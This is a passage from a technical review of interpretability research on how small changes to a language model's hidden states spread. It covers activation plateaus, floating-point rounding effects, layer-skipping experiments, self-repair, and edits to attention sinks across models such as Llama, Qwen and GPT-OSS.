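With $p = 2.3$, the mixture has to go only 4.6 percent further than either pure direction, compared with 41 percent if each direction had its own independent threshold. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were moderately misaligned with the true features. The low $p$ in real models may therefore come partly from imperfect candidate directions.

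This is better evidence for sensitive directions than the 2024 comparison, but it doesn't establish why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that a model might have learned to be robust, or might return states to a curved surface where ordinary states lie. Their preliminary attempts to find features by maximizing $p$ also produced directions that didn't otherwise behave like features.

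### Which parts of the network flatten the response

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the flattening through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They interpolated between the last-token states of two prompts, as Janiak and colleagues had done, and recorded the effect at every later layer. Every layer contributed to the plateau by making the flat parts flatter and the boundary steeper, with early layers contributing somewhat more.

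They then repeated the interpolation with some outputs frozen at their average over the steps. Freezing the attention layers' outputs had little effect on the curves, while freezing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus. The feed-forward blocks also responded most strongly to small changes near the boundary. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm had nearly the same plateaus, so normalization isn't necessary for them.

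Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied what surrounds the plateaus in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved along a circle through two states and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. Between two real states they found a barrier, a stretch where the output changed quickly. Synthetic states with the same mean and covariance as real ones also lay in slow stretches, but two synthetic states usually shared one, with no barrier between them. The real pair had the higher barrier in at least 94 percent of comparisons between a real pair and a synthetic pair.

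This refines an earlier result from Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), who reported in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that states assembled from autoencoder features have no plateaus like those around real states. In the newer experiments, a slow response near one state is not enough to identify it as real, and the boundaries between states are more informative.

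Finlayson and colleagues also used the barriers to choose how strongly to steer Llama from English towards Chinese. For each token, they picked the strength that put the state at the slowest point of the neighbouring region. On web text, 77.9 percent of next tokens were then in Chinese, compared with 74.8 percent with the best fixed strength. This modest gain shows that the regions help predict the model's output.

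*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also gives direct evidence that models can shrink a change. It tracked a vector inserted into the residual stream. Over later layers, the perturbed state became more similar in direction to the clean one, and the component along the inserted vector decayed roughly exponentially. The rising similarity alone would be weak evidence, because layers that add the same large vector to both states make them more similar without removing anything. The decay is stronger evidence, although part of the change could have moved into other directions.

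Plateaus may occur because a layer cancels what the previous layer wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that adjacent layers tend to write opposing vectors in the first two-thirds of some models. Other models show no such consistent pattern, so cancellation can't explain plateaus in general.

### When rounding hides a change

Rounding can erase much smaller changes. In 32-bit arithmetic (Float32), neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are about $9.3\times10^{-10}$ apart, so adding $10^{-10}$ to such a number leaves it unchanged, while adding $5\times10^{-10}$ rounds up to the next number, a change nearly twice as large as the amount added.

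In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, by amounts as small as a single rounding step. They then compared the final hidden states, from which each model computes its next-token probabilities. They describe three regimes.

In the constant regime, the change is below a threshold that depends on the input, and the final state stays identical to the last bit. In the chaotic regime, the change reaches the final state, but rounding errors determine its effect. In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough that its effect outweighs the rounding errors.

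The direction of the change matters only in the signal-dominated regime. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the model's Jacobian stretches changes by a factor of 615 in its most sensitive direction and by almost nothing in its least sensitive one. Changes of length 0.1 had larger effects in the more sensitive directions, as expected, but changes of length $10^{-10}$ grew by similar amounts in directions across the whole range of sensitivity. The largest change that left the final state identical averaged $9\times10^{-11}$ across all 4,096 directions and mostly varied by a factor of about 3 or less.

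Islam and colleagues attribute this to an avalanche in the early layers, where a tiny change either dies out or grows rapidly. Spread evenly over 4,096 entries, a change of length $10^{-10}$ amounts to about $1.6\times10^{-12}$ per entry. Adding this amount leaves an entry near 0.01 the same but can alter an entry near 0.00001, because representable numbers are much closer together there. The first layer then adds this entry's contribution to thousands of others. In each sum, the change either disappears in rounding or moves the result to the next representable number. This move can be far larger than the original change, and later layers pass the difference on to many more sums, some of which change too. After that, the size of the difference depends mainly on rounding and hardly at all on the direction of the original change.

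### A median of zero and a mean in the millions

To measure this instability, Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in tiny steps and divided each change in the final state by the size of the step. The median ratio was exactly zero for both models on both sets of prompts, but the mean ratios ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million.

Suppose a sweep has 1,000 steps of $10^{-12}$ each. The final state stays the same in 990 of them and moves by 0.0001 in the other ten. Each jump then counts as

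$$\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-12}} = 10^{8},$$

and the mean is

$$\frac{10 \times 10^{8} + 990 \times 0}{1000} = 10^{6}.$$

More than half of the values are zero, so the median is zero, but the mean is a million. Yet the ten jumps together can't move the final state by more than 0.001. In the real experiments, the final state never moved more than 0.0146 from its starting point, and in three of the four combinations of model and prompts it moved less than 0.0004.

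The means are large because the steps are tiny, so we can't use these means as amplification factors for larger changes. Multiplying a nudge of 0.0004 by 8.8 million would give a shift of about 3,500 in the final state, but for the prompt about France, the Jacobian limits the first-order shift to 0.0004 × 615, or about 0.25.

Averaging also separates the model's sensitivity from rounding error. A single measurement along the most sensitive direction gave a factor above 900, although the maximum for a first-order response is 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 runs with tiny random changes added to the input, the estimate fell to about 600. The same regimes appeared in other number formats, but at different sizes of change. The constant regime extended to larger changes in BF16 and only to much smaller ones in 64-bit arithmetic.

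### Tiny changes at a near-tie

A tiny shift in the final state usually leaves the most probable token unchanged. In the sweeps, that token's score (logit) was on average 0.5 to 1 higher than the runner-up's. This average lead didn't visibly change in three of the four combinations, and in the fourth it fell from 0.54 to 0.50 at its lowest.

Islam and colleagues therefore changed the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. Then they varied the embeddings along two directions at a time, by up to $10^{-8}$ each way in steps of $10^{-10}$, and recorded which token scored highest at each of roughly 40,000 points.

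The winner differed in 15 to 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring points, and the map had about 800 patches. If a coin toss had decided the winner at every point, half of the pairs would have differed. Replacing one of the directions with the one to which the model is least sensitive made little difference, as expected if rounding decides the outcome. The experiment shows what happens at a near-tie, but not how often near-ties occur in ordinary text.

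### How flat and proportional responses fit together

The studies changed states by very different amounts and measured different effects.

| Study | Size of change | Where | Measured effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | About $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ in the finest tests | Input embeddings | Final state and top token | Constant, with jumps |
| Jaca and colleagues | 0.00025 to 0.0005 | One token's embedding | Same token's state in each layer | Nearly proportional |
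| Janiak and colleagues | Up to the whole distance between two states | Last token, after layer 1 | Same token's final state | Flat, steep, flat |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Rotations past 40 degrees | Last token, before block 1 | Next-token probabilities | Flat, then rising |

A plateau doesn't have to be perfectly flat. Suppose the final state's movement, as a fraction of its total movement, follows the S-shaped curve

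$$f(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(\alpha - 0.5)}}.$$

When the interpolation is a quarter of the way from one state to the other ($\alpha = 0.25$), the final state has made less than 1 percent of its total movement. By $\alpha = 0.6$, it has made 88 percent, so there is a clear plateau with a sharp boundary. Near the start, the movement is almost exactly proportional to $\alpha$, and doubling $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.002 multiplies it by 2.02. Tiny changes like these measure the plateau's slope, and the full interpolation shows how gentle that slope is compared with the boundary.

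The growth of nudges through the early layers is also compatible with the plateaus. Plateau experiments usually compare a change with the distance between two real states, which can grow too. If a nudge doubles in length while that distance grows tenfold, the nudge shrinks to a fifth of its original size relative to the distance. No study here measured both quantities in the same model, so this explanation is untested.

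Rounding sets the lower end of the proportional range. The lower limit that Jaca and colleagues observed, about 0.0005, matches the spacing of 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the spacing there is 8,192 times finer, so a small change that is lost to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic can have a measurable effect in 32-bit.

### What a flat output implies about attention weights

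If rounding removes a change before it reaches the first layer, every later hidden state and attention weight is identical to the clean run's. This is the only case in which a flat response guarantees unchanged attention. Otherwise, a change could alter attention in a middle layer and still leave the final state unchanged.

On an activation plateau, attention can change considerably while the output stays nearly the same. The plateau builds up layer by layer, so a head just after the edit still receives most of the change. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that when only the last token's state changes, its attention scores for earlier tokens change linearly with it, because their keys stay the same. This is exact for the first attention layer after the edit if we ignore normalization.

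Suppose a head in that layer splits its attention equally between two earlier tokens at state $A$, and moving to state $B$ would raise the first token's score by 4 relative to the second's. A quarter of the way there, the score difference is 1 and the first token's weight has risen from 0.50 to 0.73. In the S-shaped example, the final state has made less than 1 percent of its total movement by that point.

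Softmax can also give the attention weights plateaus of their own. If the difference between two tokens' scores goes from 8 to −8 during the interpolation, the weight on the first token is still 0.98 a quarter of the way through, 0.50 halfway, and 0.02 at three quarters. If the difference goes only from 1 to −1, the weight falls almost in a straight line, from 0.73 to 0.27. A saturated head can switch abruptly from one token to another even when its input changes smoothly.

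The freezing experiment in GPT-2 Large shows that plateaus in the output don't depend on such switches. It doesn't show that the weights stayed constant, because the researchers froze the attention layers' outputs and didn't report the weights. Feed-forward blocks can make the output jump without a jump in attention, so a jump in the output isn't evidence that attention jumped. In many of their tests, Finlayson and colleagues removed nearly all of the context, leaving each token only itself and a start marker to attend to, so those tests can't show how attention to a longer text would change.

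Most of the plateau experiments also edit the last token and measure the effect at that same token, so no other token attends to the changed state. But later tokens do attend to an instruction at the start of a prompt, and the instruction can affect many of them at every layer, even if each one's own state lies on a wide plateau. Testing this requires changing the states of early tokens and measuring the attention of later ones.

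## Skipping an early layer for the earlier tokens

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) made a large change to the states of earlier tokens in a prompt, removing everything that one layer adds, and measured the effect on later tokens.

### Removing one layer's contribution

Layer $\ell$ contributes $c_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ to a token's hidden state. Csordás and colleagues first ran a prompt normally and saved the hidden states. They then ran it again but skipped one layer $s$, so that the state after this layer was the same as the state before it. The layers above ran as usual on the altered states. With a bar for the second run, the effect on a later layer $\ell$ is

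$$\frac{\lVert c_\ell - \bar c_\ell \rVert}{\lVert c_\ell \rVert}.$$

If a layer normally adds (3, 4) to a token's state but adds (3, 3) after the skip, the change has length 1 and the original contribution has length 5, so the effect is 0.2. An effect of 1 can mean that the layer no longer adds anything, or that it adds a vector of the same length at an angle of 60 degrees to the original.

The researchers took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, because a model might use some connections between layers only rarely. A high value can therefore come from a single token. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Earlier studies had found that skipping layers does the most damage in math.

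### Skipping the layer only for earlier tokens

In this variant, the researchers chose a position $t_s$ in the prompt, skipped the layer only for tokens up to that position, and measured only the tokens after it. The later tokens still went through every layer, so any effect on them must have come through attention.

The effect can first appear in layer $s+1$, because in layer $s$ the later tokens still attend to unchanged states. In layer $s+1$, their queries are the same as in the normal run, but the earlier tokens' keys and values are different. From layer $s+2$ on, the later tokens' own states have changed too, so their queries can also differ.

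### Early and late layers

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B clearly affected how later layers processed the later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. Csordás and colleagues present these results as heatmaps that cut off at 1 and don't give average values for the two halves.

Skipping a late layer for all tokens affected the predictions about as much as skipping an early one. But skipping a late layer for the earlier tokens had much less effect on the predictions at later tokens. The late layers seem mainly to refine each token's own prediction.

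The architecture explains part of the contrast. Skipping the last layer for earlier tokens can't affect later tokens, because no attention layer follows to carry the change to them. But a layer just above the middle still has almost 40 layers after it, so a lack of later layers doesn't explain why the effect drops there.

The size of the change may explain more of the early layers' greater influence. Layer contributions, especially those of the attention layers, became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. Skipping a late layer therefore usually causes a smaller relative change than skipping an early one. The study didn't control for this, so the heatmaps don't show whether early layers would still have more influence if every change had the same relative size.

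In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's state after a given layer with an average state, which carries no information about that token. In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, this substantially affected the answer only when done in about the first half of the layers. By the middle layers, most of the information needed from the earlier tokens had apparently reached the later ones.

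The contrast between early and late layers also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and less strongly in the Qwen 3 models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports the same contrast in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Neither additional training for long reasoning nor harder problems changed it much. As the paper defines it, however, the measurement includes the last skipped token, so some of the effect may not have passed through attention.

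The contrast depends on how a model was trained. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that started shallow and gained copies of their middle layers during training. In these models, the upper layers accounted for a larger share of the influence on later tokens than in a model trained at full depth from the start.

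### Direct and propagated effects

These measurements include both the skipped layer's direct effect on the measured layer and any effects through the layers between them. For example, skipping layer 10 may change layer 30 directly, or it may change layer 20's output, which then changes layer 30.

Csordás and colleagues measured direct effects by subtracting layer $s$'s contribution only from the input of the layer they were measuring, leaving all other layers unchanged. Few pairs of layers showed a strong direct effect on later tokens, and the two layers in a pair were often far apart. The researchers suggest that these pairs belong to mechanisms such as induction heads. In an induction head, removing the earlier layer's contribution would change a key and therefore an attention weight. But this test would not distinguish that from a later head that simply copied the earlier layer's output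 through its values.

A layer may have no direct effect on a later layer but a large propagated effect through the layers in between. The propagated effect can also be small despite a large direct effect, if a layer in between replaces what the skipped layer would have added.

Qwen 3 32B is an exception to the usual pattern. Its layers hardly used what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens until around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer seemed to pass most of the information to later tokens. An early change in this model could therefore stay in the residual stream of the earlier tokens for dozens of layers before it affected any other token.

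### Protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on protein language models, which treat a protein as text whose tokens are amino acids. It tested 26 models from seven families on 40 proteins.

Two of the families, ProGen2 and ProGen3, process a sequence from left to right, so the original procedure worked unchanged. In the other five, tokens can attend in both directions, and the models learn to fill in hidden tokens. For these, Siji and colleagues hid 15 percent of the tokens and skipped a layer at a random 20 to 80 percent of the hidden positions and 20 to 80 percent of the visible ones. They then measured the effect at the hidden positions where the layer was not skipped, which the effect could again reach only through attention.

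Most of the families showed the same contrast as the language models. In the ESM2 family it was visible at 35 million parameters, became clear at 150 million, and grew stronger with size. In the largest model, with 15 billion parameters, a large share of the layers in the second half could each be skipped with little effect on the layers above.

But all five families with attention in both directions also had a group of early layers with little effect on other positions. In ESM3, which handles both the sequence and the three-dimensional structure of a protein, this group covered much of the first half of the network. ESM3's states were similar through the first 60 percent of its layers whether it received only the sequence or only the structure, then diverged. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert both kinds of input to a common form and that most of the other computation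 happens later. The similarity is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

These findings and those for Qwen 3 32B show that a change's effect on later tokens depends on which layers pass information between tokens, as well as on how early the change happens.

### When later components make up for a removed one

A weak effect can also reflect self-repair, in which other components make up for the removed one.

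In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used a 32-layer DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt. They compared the layer's direct effect on the score of the predicted word with the total effect of the replacement, which includes the response of later layers. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Some later attention layers contributed more than before, and some feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the score lowered it less. The direct effect best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance.

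The 70 percent figure doesn't apply to early layers. Replacing an early layer's output had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers affect the model's output mainly through later layers.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. The amount restored varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

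Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to normalization. Removing a head's output often shortens the final state, so normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. For example, if a head adds 1 to a score and a neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. They had the impression that self-repair doesn't occur for previous-token heads and induction heads, but they didn't test this systematically. If they are right, self-repair may be weakest for some of the heads that most affect later attention.

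These studies left open whether backup components switch on when something is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence that they are already at work in the normal run. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

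$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

For example, a component with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$ contributes −1 in the normal run and 0.5 when the signal is neutral. An experiment that only removes the signal would make this change look like a repair of 1.5, although the component followed the same rule throughout. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative slope. In GPT-2 small's task with two names, the method could test ten heads, and seven of them also followed a line with a negative slope.

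Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in this study. This doesn't refute the earlier estimate of 30 percent, because removing a head often shortens the final state, while replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so. The four larger models were also tested on only one task, with the answer measured at a single token.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for dormant backups, which are components that matter little until others are removed. The linear rule could also produce such backups. A component with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes 0 in the normal run and 1 when the signal is neutral.

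### Repair in the next layer

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* gives more direct evidence about skipped early layers. Adjacent layers wrote opposing vectors in five of the seven model families it covers. The researchers scaled one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size before the next layer received it. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer wrote partly in the removed contribution's direction, and this effect was strongest in the early layers.

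The next layer fully cancelled some directions and reinforced others. Suppose layer 5 adds 1 along a direction and layer 6 subtracts 1. If we skip layer 5 and layer 6 then subtracts nothing, the sum after layer 6 is the same with or without the skip. But layer 6's contribution has changed, so the measure used by Csordás and colleagues shows a strong effect there and none in the layers above. If this happens at the skipped tokens, the difference can reach later tokens only through the heads in layer 6.

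A weak effect in higher layers can mean that later tokens don't use what the skipped layer would have added, or that the next layer has already compensated for the missing output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used norm-matched random controls in an image model and found that compensation depended on the removed block's content, not only on the size of the change. No similar control exists for the later-token experiment.

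### Changed weights or changed values

The later-token experiment shows that large changes to early layers at earlier tokens can alter later hidden states through attention. It doesn't show that any attention weight changed. In this example, a later token attends to two skipped tokens, and its head outputs a single number:

| What changes | Attention weights | Values | Output | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
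| Nothing | 0.5, 0.5 | 10, 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the weights | 0.3, 0.7 | 10, 0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Only the values | 0.5, 0.5 | 6, 0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8, 0.2 | 6.25, 0 | 5 | 0 |

The second and third rows give the same result for different reasons. In the last row, the attention has shifted considerably, but the measure shows no effect.

The size of the change is also a problem, because skipping a layer removes its whole contribution, while an instruction might change each state only slightly. If the error-correction hypothesis is right, a small fraction of the change from skipping could disappear even where the full change has a large effect, so the results can't simply be scaled down.

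A better experiment would use the same prompts and positions but remove different fractions of the layer's contribution, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100 percent. At each level, researchers would measure the total variation distance between the later tokens' attention weights and those in the normal run. They would compare this distance with the distances caused by rounding and by random changes of the same length at the same tokens.

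Layer $s+1$ is the best place to start because the later tokens' queries are still unchanged there. Giving this layer only the skipped tokens' changed keys would show the effect of the attention weights, and giving it only their changed values would show the effect of the values. *Copy Suppression* (2023) separates the two parts of a head in a similar way. It restricts a GPT-2 head to one proposed function, lowering the score of words the model is about to repeat. Restricting only how the head chooses tokens preserved 95 percent of its effect, and restricting only what it passes on preserved 81 percent.

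Researchers could repeat the partial skip with the later tokens' attention weights frozen in the layers above. If freezing them removed most of the skip's effect on later hidden states, the early layer would have acted mainly by changing where later tokens attend.

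## A small edit after layer 1 and attention to the first token

Csordás and colleagues removed a layer's entire contribution and measured the effect on later hidden states. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, changed the hidden states by only a few percent and measured the effect on later attention weights to the first token of a prompt, which receives a great deal of attention in most language models.

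### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention even when it carries little meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term and reported that the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave the first token more than half of its attention, except in the bottom two layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reported that Llama 3.1 405B gives the first token almost 80 percent of its attention in a typical prompt.

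A head's attention weights normally sum to one, so it must attend somewhere even when no token is useful to it. The first token tends to have value vectors with small norms, so a head that uses it as a sink adds little to the residual stream. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the preceding token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise.

Sinks can also limit how far a perturbation spreads. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The states of other tokens changed much more when the prompt lacked the start-of-text marker that normally serves as the sink. If a token gives 80 percent of its attention to the sink and 5 percent to the changed word, removing the sink while keeping the other scores unchanged would raise the changed word's share to 25 percent. An edit that changes a head's attention to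 the first token therefore also changes how much attention the head gives to the other tokens.

### How early layers create a sink

The causal mask allows the first token to attend only to itself, so its attention outputs contain no information from other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced what happens next to the first token's state in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks add extremely large values to a few of the state's entries. This happens for more than 98 percent of each model's vocabulary when those tokens come first. Normalization then divides the state by its length, which the large entries dominate. The first token therefore has nearly the same normalized state, and nearly the same key, in every prompt. Heads whose queries lie closer to this key than to other tokens' keys attend mostly to the first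 token.

Disrupting this early step can remove the sink on the first token. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025) deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. In later layers, the share of heads with a sink on that token fell from at least 85 percent to zero. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026) swapped the first two tokens' position signals, which the first feed-forward block writes. The average attention weight on the first token in later layers fell from 0.563 to 0.035.

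These edits are large, and by the same mechanism, small ones should have much less effect. If the large values are 100 times as long as the rest of the first token's state, halving them rotates the normalized state by only about half a degree, so the key hardly changes and the attention sink remains.

The mechanism isn't universal. Sun and colleagues trained models with other kinds of normalization and found strong sinks without such large values. Yang and Song found that in Qwen3-8B, a sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts, before the extreme values appeared at layer 6.

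### Changing only the singular values

Yang and Song edit the hidden states of all the tokens together, in six steps.

1. Run the model through layer $\ell$ and collect the hidden states in a matrix $H$, with one row per token.
2. Subtract the average state $\mu$ from every row, and apply a singular value decomposition to the result: $H - \mathbf{1}\mu^\top = U\,\text{diag}(\sigma)\,V^\top$.
3. Change the 32 largest singular values along a fixed pattern $d$, so that $\log \sigma' = \log \sigma + \eta d$.
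4. Rescale the singular values to restore the original sum of their squares, called the energy.
5. Rebuild the matrix as $H' = \mathbf{1}\mu^\top + U\,\text{diag}(\sigma')\,V^\top$.
6. Adjust $\eta$ until the edit has the chosen relative size, $\rho = \lVert H' - H \rVert / \lVert H \rVert$, where the norm treats all the entries of a matrix as one long vector.

For a single token, the decomposition reads

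$$h_i = \mu + \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_{ik}\, v_k.$$

Each singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much the tokens vary along one direction $v_k$. Raising or lowering it moves the tokens further apart or closer together along that direction, without changing the average state or the directions.

Suppose the average state is zero and the two singular values are 4 and 3. An edit of relative size 0.05 can change them to 4.14 and 2.80. Reversing the sign of $\eta$ gives 3.85 and 3.20. The energy is 25 in all three cases. The two edited matrices differ by about 10 percent, because each differs from the original by 5 percent in nearly opposite directions.

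Yang and Song derived the pattern $d$ from two groups of ordinary prompts to Qwen2.5-7B. In one group, a sink formed within the three layers after layer 1, and in the other it formed later or not at all. The pattern $d$ is the average difference between the two groups' singular values after layer 1, on a logarithmic scale. Yang and Song say that a sink forms at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3, counting only reading tokens from position 16 on.

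The choice of $d$ rests on evidence that singular values help predict when a sink will form. Adding them to measurements of current attention raised the average precision of predictions one layer ahead from 0.857 to 0.913, where 1 is the maximum. The signal was clearest two to three layers before the sink formed, but its strength varied between sets of prompts. On 372 new prompts for Qwen3, the estimated gain two layers ahead was no longer clearly different from zero.

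The edit takes place after layer $\ell$ has computed its attention, so it can't affect that layer's attention weights. Yang and Song confirmed this in every run. Any difference in attention must appear in layer $\ell+1$ or above.

### Attention in the next layer

Yang and Song applied edits of relative size 0.05 after layer 1 of Qwen2.5-7B, using 50 prompts. They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second of 28. The feed-forward blocks that create the large values are in layers 3 and 4, after the edit.

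In layer 2, the average attention weight on the first token was 0.0214 lower with the edit along $d$ than with the opposite edit (95 percent confidence interval 0.0185 to 0.0242). The difference had the same sign in 48 of the 50 prompts, which rounding errors are unlikely to produce. The share of heads with an average weight above 0.3 also fell by 2.7 percentage points, or less than one of the layer's 28 heads per prompt.

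The figure of 0.0214 is the difference between two runs with opposite edits, so if the response is symmetric, each edit alone changed the weight by about 0.011. Even the full difference requires only a small change in scores. In a head that gives the first token 30 percent of its attention, lowering that token's score by about 0.1 relative to the others would reduce its weight by 0.0214.

The effect of this change on the head's output depends on how much attention the other tokens get. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.80, reducing that weight by 0.0214 raises the total weight on the other tokens from 0.20 to about 0.22, an increase of 11 percent. If the head gives the first token a weight of 0.20, the same reduction raises the total on the other tokens by less than 3 percent.

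The edit lowered the first token's score relative to its strongest competitor. For each head, Yang and Song calculated the query–key preference

$$M = \log a_{\text{first}} - \log \max_{j \neq \text{first}} a_j,$$

which equals the difference between the two tokens' scores. Changes in this preference and in the attention weight had the same sign in 97.7 percent of combinations of prompt and head, and their correlation was 0.544.

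Softmax makes much of this agreement inevitable. With only two tokens, the preference and the weight would always change in the same direction. The correlation is well below 1 partly because the same change in scores changes the weights less in saturated heads. The calculation also doesn't separate the effect of the queries from that of the keys, because the edit altered both.

Moving along $d$ reduced attention to the first token. This is surprising because $d$ points from prompts whose sink forms later towards prompts whose sink forms soon, and moving along it might be expected to increase that attention. Singular values that help to predict a sink therefore don't simply cause it, and their predictive value may come from other properties of the hidden states that the edit doesn't change.

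### Random edits of the same size

The layer-2 measurement compared only the two opposite edits along $d$. For attention in later layers, Yang and Song added a norm-matched control. They drew 64 random patterns of change in the singular values, adjusted each to the same relative size, and measured how much later sink strength differed between each pattern and its opposite.

In Qwen2.5, the gaps for $d$ were −0.0054 (p = 0.062), −0.0083 (p = 0.031) and −0.0173 (p = 0.015) at relative edit sizes of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. Making the edit four times larger made the gap about three times larger, so the response was closer to proportional than to the flat plateaus seen in some models' outputs.

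Yang and Song repeated the test in GLM-Z1-32B, an open reasoning model, and in GPT-OSS-20B, which needs a different measurement. Its layers alternate between full attention and a 128-token window, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and each head has a learned term in the softmax that lets it attend to nothing. In the windowed layers, the first token's weight is zero by design once it is outside the window. Yang and Song therefore edited the states after layer 10 and averaged the effect over the full-attention layers 11, 13 and 15. Layer 10 of 24 is well above the bottom of the network, so this experiment doesn't test an early edit.

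| Model | Relative size | Gap along $d$ | Middle 95 percent of random gaps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 | 0.025 | −0.0153 | −0.0121 to 0.0095 | 0.031 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.05 | −0.0298 | −0.0277 to 0.0217 | 0.031 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.1 | −0.0502 | −0.0457 to 0.0343 | 0.046 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.025 | +0.0563 | −0.0554 to 0.0555 | 0.046 |

All four gaps lie just outside the random range. With 64 random patterns, a p-value of 0.031 means that one of them had an effect at least as extreme, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.015. This is weak evidence that $d$ is special, but some of the random edits changed later attention almost as much as $d$ did. That supports the more general claim that changing the hidden states by a few percent can alter later attention weights.

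The GPT-OSS experiment is the most carefully designed of the three. After a six-prompt pilot, Yang and Song fixed the layer, pattern, size and measurement, then tested 30 new prompts. The gap was positive in all 30. Estimating $d$ from about half of the original prompts gave nearly the same effect each time. The edits changed the next-token probabilities only slightly (average KL divergence 0.011), about as much as random edits did. Attention to the first token can therefore shift by several hundredths while the output stays much the same.

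The gap is positive in GPT-OSS and negative in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, but $d$ also represents different things in these models. In GPT-OSS, $d$ points from prompts with weak later sinks towards prompts with strong ones, so a positive gap is expected. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, $d$ reflects when the sink forms. The opposite signs may therefore come from how the researchers constructed $d$ as well as from differences between the models.

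Even within one model, the effect depends on the prompt. In GLM-Z1, the gap at size 0.05 was −0.099 for prompts whose sink was at least eight layers away, more than three times the average. For prompts within four layers of forming a sink, the gap was small and positive. Yang and Song made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test. If the pattern holds, changing the singular values has the largest effect at a different stage from the one where they best predict a sink.

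### The edit keeps its length but turns

To find out why the layer of the edit matters, Yang and Song applied the same pattern one or two layers earlier. They compared the change that reached the original layer with the change they had made there directly.

| Model | Layer of direct edit | Layer of earlier edit | Size of direct change | Size of earlier change on arrival | Share of singular-value change retained | Cosine with direct change |
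|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 10 | 9 | 2.5% | 3.0% | About 100% | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS | 10 | 8 | 2.5% | 3.5% | About 96% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 2.8% | About 24% | 0.18 |

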